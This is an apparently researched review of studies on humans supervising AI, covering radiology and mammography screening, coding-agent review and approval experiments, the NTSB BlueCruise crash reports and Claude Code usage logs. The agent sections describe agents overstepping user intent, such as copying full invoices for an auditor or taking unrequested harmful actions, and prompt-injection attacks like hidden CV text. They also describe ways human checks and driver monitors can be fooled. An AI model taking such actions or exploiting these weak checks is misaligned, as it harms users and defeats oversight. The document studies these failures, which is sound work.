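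The AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to its own but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, improved their accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines evidence according to Bayes' rule. Their model is

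log(odds with AI) = b × log(LR) + d × log(odds without AI)

where

- the odds are the radiologist's probability that the abnormality is present, divided by her probability that it is absent;
- LR, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent;
- b is the weight she gives to the AI's evidence;
- d is the weight she gives to her own.

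An ideal reasoner would set both weights, b and d, to 1. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as b greater than d, and automation neglect as b less than d. The radiologists' answers best fitted automation neglect.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an abnormality (odds of 0.25), and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 6. The ideal reasoner would multiply the two to get odds of 1.5, or a 60 percent chance. A radiologist with b = 0.5 and d = 1 would reach only 38 percent.

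This calculation assumes that the AI's evidence is independent of hers. But both come partly from the same X-ray, so some of the AI's evidence repeats what she has already taken into account. If the prediction adds only a likelihood ratio of 2 to what she knows, the correct answer is 33 percent. At 38 percent she has moved too far, even though she gave the AI's evidence half the normal weight. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the two sources of evidence as independent.

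Radiologists can therefore undervalue an AI in general and still accept some of its wrong advice, which makes the two experiments easier to reconcile. The experiments also differed in design. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists a single category with no sign of doubt, while Agarwal and colleagues gave them probabilities and explained how the AI had performed in earlier research.

Lack of motivation does not seem to have been the main problem. Some radiologists could win a $120 bonus, with a chance that rose with their accuracy, but this made no significant difference. The participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, although only the original radiologists were responsible for the patients' care. This is a weak reason to doubt that more responsibility would have made the participants more accurate, because the two groups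 may have differed in skill.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence correctly, it is usually best to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to both. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, argued for separate roles in a 2025 editorial with the physician Eric Topol. In the RSNA (2025) press release, Rajpurkar describes the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

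In a 2026 study covered in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, AI made radiologists faster but no more accurate. But radiologists can correctly overrule an AI. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of them. That count excludes cases where they wrongly agreed with the AI.

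*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) bears more directly on shared responsibility. Radiologists gave the second reading of mammograms that either an AI or a colleague had read first. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high with an AI as the first reader as with a colleague. The radiologists seem to have been more willing to overrule an AI than a colleague, much as people in the lending experiments took more responsibility with an AI partner than with a human one. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8 percent, compared with 85.0 percent with a colleague) because the AI raised more false alarms.

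### Growing agreement in a hospital system

In daily practice, radiologists may come to rely on an AI more over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a hospital system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs, using data on 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged in its first year of use, but only 12 percent by the second. When the AI found no clot, they agreed with it about 97 percent of the time throughout.

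Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that the radiologists may have learned how often the AI was right, or may have developed automation bias. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, which is mildly reassuring, but they are too crude a measure to reveal occasional missed clots.

The software also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's alerts. Radiologists who did this at a moderate rate accepted 91 percent of the flagged clots, compared with 81 percent both for those who rarely did it and for those who did it very often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least active radiologists were bypassing the AI and the most active were vetting it. If so, a hospital can't tell from the rate of disagreement alone whether its radiologists are checking carefully.

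### The Swedish screening trial

MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, tested AI in breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total. This reduced the number of readings by 44 percent, from about 2.1 per woman to 1.2.

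The AI also gave a second opinion. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain that radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but could see the AI's marks on suspicious areas only after turning them on at the end of the reading. The researchers hoped the score would make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones, which they call a beneficial bias. This bias is consistent with signal detection theory, since cancers are more common among high-risk images.

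*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to the women in the two years after screening. The table combines these results with the earlier ones.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
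| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. They were 12 percent less common with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent less common to 18 percent more common, so chance could easily explain the difference. The news release on ecancer still presents it as a reduction. The trial shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, which is what Gommers and colleagues set out to test.

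The increase in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused harm. However, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to lead to unnecessary treatment.

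The radiologists were told to recall every woman whose mammogram the AI placed in roughly the highest-risk 1 percent, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 percent of these women. This shows that they used their own judgement instead of simply accepting the AI's assessments, though some of the women they did not recall may have had cancer.

For most women in the AI group, one radiologist read the scans instead of two. Losing a colleague to share the decision with might make a radiologist feel more responsible, while gaining an AI might have the opposite effect. The trial measured cancers, recalls and workload, so its results cannot separate these two possible effects.

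### A safety net in German screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 German sites, in a project called PRAIM. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose between ordinary software and a viewer with AI. The viewer tagged mammograms as "normal" if the AI rated them clearly unsuspicious. When a radiologist dismissed a mammogram that the AI rated highly suspicious, the viewer's safety net raised an alert and marked the suspicious area.

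At least one radiologist used the viewer for 260,739 women. The safety net appeared 2,233 times in this group, and radiologists changed their decision in 1,077 of these cases (48 percent), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other radiologist may have caught some of them.

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 160 screening examinations overall. In the cost-benefit account, p is therefore much higher after an alert, so a second look is more likely to be worthwhile. Radiologists did spend longer on mammograms with an alert, a median of 99 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither an alert nor a "normal" tag.

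The radiologists kept their original decision in the other 1,156 cases. Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know how many of these women had cancer, so the 48 percent cannot show whether radiologists changed their minds too often or too rarely.

Radiologists may also change a decision because they look at the image again or because they defer to the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they had changed their ratings after seeing an AI's output. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and a similar number said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

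Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the viewer and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women either way. These are estimates from a statistical model, because PRAIM was not randomised. Some radiologists looked at the tags first, read the "normal" mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to ordinary software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, but adjustment is less reliable than randomisation.

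### Better screening with less careful reading

The "normal" tags may have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms, about half the time they spent on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Clearly normal images take less time to read anyway, so a better test is how many cancers radiologists found in mammograms that the AI classed as normal. They found 20 in 154,891 such mammograms (1.3 per 10,000) in the AI group, and 25 in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000) in the control group, where both radiologists used ordinary software.

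One would expect this pattern if the tags lulled radiologists into missing cancers. However, the difference is of borderline statistical significance, and the two groups of mammograms may have differed in other ways. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with "normal" mammograms, which does not suggest that they were approving those mammograms unread.

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among the "normal" mammograms, 16 more than they did. Even if the tags caused that entire shortfall, the programme would still have increased detection overall, because the safety net led to 204 diagnoses.

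The same reasoning applies to a second opinion. Suppose an AI flags nine cancers out of ten, and radiologists' sensitivity on the one it misses falls by 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking study. That lowers their sensitivity across all cancers by 3.2 points. The AI's correct warnings offset this loss if they raise radiologists' sensitivity on the other nine by about 3.6 points.

A screening programme's results can improve while its radiologists become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The experiments with wrong advice overstate this problem because they include far more AI errors than a hospital would see. But good overall results can hide it, and patients whose cancers the AI misses may be worse off than they would have been without the AI.

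Reading the "normal" mammograms carefully also takes a lot of time. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, radiologists spent roughly 84 hours for each cancer they found among them, counting only one reader per mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody read these images, the programme would still find 16.7 percent more cancers than screening without AI and recall 15 percent fewer women. It would, however, miss the 20 cancers that radiologists found in these images. As in the drone experiment, a person adds little where the AI is nearly always right.

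### What radiologists say about their responsibility

None of the reading experiments and screening studies above reports how responsible radiologists felt. Researchers have asked about responsibility in interviews and surveys, mostly in general terms. In *From resistance to reliance* (2026), nine of 18 radiologists were willing to take full responsibility for AI-related errors. Four were unsure who should be accountable, and four thought the developers should be, particularly if the AI worked without human supervision.

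Several clinicians in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026), an interview study in cancer care, also considered themselves responsible. One said that an error is "always on the radiologist, not on the AI", because radiologists have to check the AI's results.

Opinions were more divided in a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*. Forty-one percent of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a harmful AI result, and another 41 percent preferred to share it with the manufacturer. Legal responsibility is closer to blame than to felt responsibility. Researchers have also studied blame with mock jurors.

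The interviews give little evidence that radiologists readily hand responsibility to an AI. But people may describe their duties more firmly in an interview than they feel them on the two-hundredth normal mammogram of the day. To test whether feeling responsible affects how radiologists read scans, researchers could repeat the eye-tracking experiment and ask them, before they learn the diagnosis, how responsible they feel for each reading. If those who feel less responsible also look less at the cancers the AI has missed, even when they trust the AI equally, that would be some evidence of blame dilution.

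## Hidden-error tests with people supervising coding agents

Two hidden-error tests from 2026 measured how well people supervise coding agents. In one, programmers reviewed code that an agent had written and fixed 39 percent of the defects that passed the automatic checks. In the other, each tester approved or refused an agent's commands one at a time, and only 14 percent refused the one dangerous command.

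### Code that was wrong but passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function directly into the participant's file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They could hand in the function only after it passed automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

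Of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct in two, had a silent defect in two (it broke a requirement but passed the checks), and failed visibly in two, with a comment explaining the problem. Each participant did one task of each kind, saw the results of their three solutions, and then did three more.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The catch rate ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks.

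The easiest defect to catch was in a billing function that added up what each member owed. It should have subtracted refunds and ignored cancelled charges, but it ignored both. Suppose a participant tried these three examples:

| Example | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| $40 charge, and a $25 charge that the member cancelled | $40 | $40 |
| $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

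Only the last example reveals the defect. A participant who tried only the first two could feel she had tested the code and still have no evidence about refunds. Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect.

Only one of 12 participants fixed the defect in a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. The code treated a class that started at 10:00 as overlapping with one that ended at 10:00 because the agent had written "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on this task, compared with 6.1 on billing, so haste alone does not explain the low catch rate.

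### How far the checks got

Dissanayake and colleagues used messages, test runs and edits to trace how far participants got with each silent defect.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which makes 28.

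The most common failure was to do extra checks without examining a relevant risk. In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five tasks, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant. These are not cases of nominal sign-off in the usual sense, because the participants did try to examine the work. They relied on the required checks alone in only six tasks.

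The catch rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. About 91 percent of participants made an extra check in each round, but in the second their checks were better aimed and they recognised more of the defects. Seeing their earlier results may have taught them that the agent made subtle mistakes. They also had more practice by then, and someone had just shown them their failures, which might have made them feel more answerable.

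### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to evaluate it, such as reading the code or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

Participants missed 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79 percent) they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. It also barely changed after the first round, although most participants had just learned that they had missed a defect.

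Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked gave more useful answers. The sixteen who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points out of 5 higher on the task where they caught the defect. People seem to have some idea when they have checked more carefully than usual, even if they overestimate what their checking achieved. But an employer could not use these ratings to compare staff, because participants who generally rated themselves higher did not check more than others.

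Participants were not typing for 62 percent of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43 percent on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during the pauses, so software that counts keystrokes could rate a more careful reviewer as less engaged. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate successes from failures.

Redesigned displays can increase people's confidence in wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers that an agent had found on the web. A new display listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. There was no meaningful difference in accuracy between the new display (77 percent) and the standard one (73 percent). But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average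 confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard one. In an earlier study by the same team, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

None of these ratings measures felt responsibility. A programmer's confidence that the code works doesn't show whether she thinks she or the agent should answer for it if it fails. The circuit-board experiment measured both effort and felt responsibility, and both were high among people who missed defects.

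### Does a visible failure make people more alert?

A visible failure might make people check the next piece of code more carefully. In the Python experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) when the task with the defect came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when a task with correct code came in between.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more alert and that a single success was enough to relax them again. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and their results were worse than fading alertness would explain. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure caught it 39 percent of the time. If the extra alertness had worn off, the six should have returned to about that rate, but they fell far below it. Differences between the people or the tasks may account for much of the gap,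 although the researchers tried to adjust for task difficulty.

### One dangerous command among many

The programmers knew they had a whole function to review, whereas a developer who approves commands makes much smaller decisions far more often. Anthropic tested this kind of approval in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used its coding agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

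Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands when they came early in a session, and about 5 percent when they came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, an automated check that can replace the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent) and did no worse in longer sessions.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that it allowed. That leaves 137 commands that both stopped and 110 that neither did. Testers caught about 5 percent of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, so they did worst where a second check was most needed.

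With so many testers, chance can hardly explain the low catch rate. But the testers had no stake in the code and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any damage. A developer who might lose a week's work would have more reason to read the command. However, people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated.

The decline in the catch rate during the session is hard to attribute to declining attention, because Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the late group would contain more careless people, and the catch rate would fall even if nobody became less attentive.

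Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in an article announcing that the product would become the default. A classifier that refused everything would catch every dangerous command, so it also matters how often it blocks harmless ones, but Anthropic does not report false alarms from this experiment for either the testers or the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes company figures for real use, where the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and missed 17 percent of harmful ones. These doubts concern the comparison with the classifier more than the testers' own performance.

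Both coding experiments also cover only part of a developer's supervision. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they also set limits before an agent starts, plan the work with it and watch it in real time. Missing a prompt is less risky for a developer who has denied the agent access to important folders.

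### Agents that browse, shop and send email

People notice even less when nobody has asked them to look for errors. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to do with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, hidden text in a CV changed how the agent ranked the candidates. Each participant did three tasks, all of which contained an attack.

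Among participants who saw only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6 percent reported anything unusual, even counting those who were unsure. The figure was 20 percent with a constant reminder beside the agent's answers, and 25 percent with an alert that interrupted participants when the output was suspicious. Before they began, about 75 percent of participants felt confident they could spot problems with AI. Li and colleagues give conflicting sizes for the three groups, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low rates overall.

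Supervising an agent can protect people from manipulation without making them more observant. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people used websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance or items slipped into the shopping cart. They did half of the tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other half. When supervising the agent, participants avoided 10 of the 16 designs more often and two less often, but they reported noticing fewer manipulations. They often avoided a manipulation by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, and several participants looked only at the product it had chosen.

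Sometimes the approval prompt leaves out what a supervisor needs to know. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so even someone who reads the prompt carefully could approve sending the file.

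Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt. They approved 33 percent when they could also see the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's actions, and 24 percent when the prompt combined the same facts into a statement of the consequence. The difference between 33 and 24 percent could be due to chance. Approval of safe requests fell only from 92 to 86 percent, but a typical decision took at least twice as long as with the conventional prompt. The volunteers had the same amount at stake with every prompt, so a stronger sense of responsibility is unlikely to explain the improvement.

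Even people with no programming background can stop a fair share of an agent's unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) simulated a day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 60 percent of the unwanted ones. Others, who first wrote rules for what the agent could do, blocked only 40 percent. They mostly chose to be asked each time, then approved most of the unwanted actions they were asked about. They felt just as much in control as the first group.

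However, not every approval in that experiment was a mistake. Of the people who approved every action, 88 percent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21 percent let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some may have wanted the agent to make the call.

### Lost responsibility, habit or rare errors?

In the Python experiment, the agent wrote the first version of every function, and in Anthropic's experiment, testers had the same job at the fiftieth prompt as at the fifth. Because the agent's share of the work did not change, blame dilution does not readily explain why catch rates varied between tasks or fell during a session. The testers might have felt less and less responsible for some other reason, but neither study measured how responsible they felt.

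Habit is a more natural explanation for the decline. In the interview study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Fatigue would produce the same decline, so a better test would give some testers a break before the dangerous command.

The testers could also have learned that dangerous commands are rare. If a tester starts with no idea how often they occur and has seen n harmless ones, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next command is dangerous. That chance is 14 percent after five harmless commands and 2 percent after 50, so she has much less reason to read the next one.

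Yet a 2 percent risk can still justify a check if the damage is real. With the figures used earlier for the developer ($10,000 of damage, an even chance of finding the error and $5 for a check), reading the command would be worth almost $100. Clicking through because errors are rare is sensible only if the damage is small or, as in this experiment, falls on nobody. The testers' lack of a stake may therefore explain much of the low catch rate. This is a form of low responsibility, but it comes from the experiment and not from sharing the work with an AI.

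Catch rates in the other tests give only limited support to an explanation based on rarity.

| Test | How common the errors were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One command per session | 13.6% |
| Li and colleagues, disclaimer only | Every task | 8.6% noticed anything |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Two tasks in six, plus two visible failures | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Half of all requests | 45% |
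| Yan, approval of every action | Seven actions in 18 | 60% |

People generally caught more errors where errors were more common, but the tests differ in many other ways. Li and colleagues found very low detection rates even though every task contained an attack. A person who never notices an error will believe that errors are rare, even when they are common.

Rarity also cannot explain why the programmers missed errors in finished code, since two thirds of the functions they received had some kind of defect. Their main difficulty seems to have been knowing what to test. In the cost-benefit account, their d (the chance that a check finds the error) was low, and more checks of the same kind would not have helped much.

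Blame dilution could explain some of the generic checks. A programmer who asks the agent to check its own code hands over part of the review as well as the writing, perhaps because she sees correctness as the agent's job. She may also not know what else to try. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to need as much effort, which is a reason to check less that is unrelated to sharing blame. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no difference. This is weak evidence, with only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but a difference in knowledge explains the result more simply than a difference in felt responsibility.

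## What records from systems in use show

Researchers who plant errors know what a supervisor should have caught, but the people they test often have little to lose. Records from real use cover supervisors whose decisions have consequences, but rarely show which decisions were wrong. Crash recorder data show where two drivers were looking before they hit stationary cars. Usage logs show how often developers approve a coding agent's requests, and police and insurance records show how often officers and doctors accepted a computer's proposals.

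### The last five seconds in San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads as long as they keep watching. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs the crash largely from the Ford's own data.

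The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h), slightly above the speed limit. The road was straight and lit, and the driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just steered around it. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or swerved.

A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's gaze, and the car stored five readings a second from the end of the trip.

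| Seconds before impact | Where the driver was looking | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

He looked at the road for one second out of five, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. The car covered about 130 metres while he looked at the screen, following directions to a charging station.

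The monitoring system nevertheless rated him attentive for all five seconds, with medium to high confidence. It classified drivers as distracted only if they looked away continuously for more than five seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five, or 96 percent of the time, and never receive an alert.

This driver received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That does not quite fit the timing of the alerts, because he must have looked away at least 34 seconds before impact to trigger the first one. Investigators also could not tell where he was looking for much of the time between the alerts, so he may have looked away for longer than they calculated.

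The driver remembered it differently. According to Ford's notes of a conversation about two weeks later, he said that "he was definitely paying attention to the road" and did not recall any alerts from the car. He had an obvious reason to say he was attentive, but he may also have believed it. The programmers who missed defects in an agent's code were usually confident in their work too.

Even when his eyes were on the road, he may have had too little time to understand what he saw. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment in which people briefly viewed driving scenes. When only 1 percent of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 percent of trials. A driver on a quiet highway at night has little reason to expect a stationary car. A record of his gaze is therefore better evidence that he was inattentive when he looked away than that he was attentive when he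 looked ahead.

### Why he looked away

The NTSB concludes that the driver was distracted because he relied too much on the automation. He had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and shown that he knew how BlueCruise worked. Complacency is a plausible explanation, but the gaze data cannot confirm it. People look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too, and this car stored detailed gaze data only when BlueCruise was on and an event such as a crash or sudden braking triggered the recorder. Investigators therefore had no comparable data on how often he looked away when he drove without BlueCruise.

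He may also have expected too much of the car. Ford designed its cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for vehicles the sensors had never detected moving, because false alarms could make the car brake for no reason. The owner's manual does not specifically mention this limit. If he assumed the car would brake for a stopped vehicle, he made the same mistake as the Volvo employees on the test track, and he could have made it while feeling fully responsible for the driving.

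The module that should have stored data on the car's own response recorded nothing about the crash, so it is unknown whether the collision warning sounded. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, although the car's hazard lights were still flashing when the police arrived.

### A driver who faced the road in Philadelphia

Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in a highway work zone in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. The monitoring system recorded the Mach-E's driver as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash, and rated her attentive with high confidence.

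A photograph from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car. When he looked at a phone held there, the system recorded that he was looking at the road.

The driver had also been drinking. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes a driver impaired. She was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. At the speed limit, she would have had almost eight seconds to see the stopped cars instead of about five, although a car that swerved around them just ahead of her may have blocked her view for some of that time.

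The NTSB lists overreliance on the automation alongside alcohol, the phone and speed. Alcohol or the phone alone could explain why she did not brake, so this crash is much weaker evidence about supervision than the one in San Antonio. The NTSB (2026) news release names overreliance as a factor in both crashes but does not mention that she had been drinking.

Crash data also leave out uneventful trips, during which many drivers may glance back and forth as the San Antonio driver did. Even the number of crashes is uncertain. Ford reported 35 incidents involving Level 2 systems to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2025, but the NTSB considers such crashes likely to be underreported. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. The data cannot establish how often drivers stop paying attention, but they do show that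 a system can log a driver as attentive when he or she is not.

### What a 97 percent approval rate can mean

Usage logs from coding agents cover ordinary sessions as well as disasters, so they are better than records of disasters alone for measuring how often something happens. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex.

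A careful developer could have the same approval rate. Suppose that out of 1,000 commands, five are harmful and another 25 are harmless but unwanted, such as running the wrong set of tests. A developer who reads every command and refuses those 30 approves 97 percent. So does one who refuses 30 at random, but that developer will most likely stop none of the harmful ones. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

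Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic had earlier put the rate at 93 percent, which *Let the Agent Do It?* cites as a sign of approval fatigue. If that figure is comparable to the later 97 percent, refusals have fallen from 7 percent to 3 percent. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may now propose fewer commands that deserve a refusal.

The 97 percent also excludes commands that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

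These settings could make the approval rate misleading in either direction. Developers who have stopped reviewing commands no longer count toward the rate, so those who remain may be more careful than average. But a developer who exempts only safe commands will see mostly risky ones, and a 97 percent approval rate for those would be more worrying than the same rate across all commands.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes for approval, a far higher rate than for commands. A plan covers a whole task and arrives before the work begins, when asking for changes is easy. If reading a plan and reading a command each took a minute, a developer would spend less than three minutes for each plan she rejected and about 33 minutes for each command. In the cost-benefit account, that is a good reason to concentrate on plans. The calculation may undervalue reading commands, though,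 because people who click through prompts miss some commands they would have refused if they had read them.

A developer who saw the whole job as the agent's responsibility would presumably approve its plans without much thought too. The rejected plans therefore suggest that developers, at least those who ask for plans, still feel responsible for some of the job. They may feel responsible for what the agent sets out to do but leave the safety of each command to the agent.

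Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. It found seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This suggests that human approval was the weaker filter, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions of each kind the safety system flagged.

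### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

On its own, this could look like growing neglect. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions behind them interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 percent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

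Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. A beginner who approves each action is in the loop and can stop the agent at the next prompt, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user who has switched off the prompts is on the loop and intervenes mainly by interrupting. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, they would probably interrupt less often.

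This is a reasonable interpretation, but the increase in interruptions may exaggerate how closely experienced users watch. If their turns last 1.8 times as long, they could interrupt 9 percent of turns while interrupting no more often per minute than beginners. The groups also contain different people, because many beginners never reach 750 sessions. Those who do may have preferred to work this way from the start.

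Users also interrupt agents for different reasons. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7 percent, the user had received enough help to continue alone. A developer who interrupts because the agent is slow may not have read any of its work.

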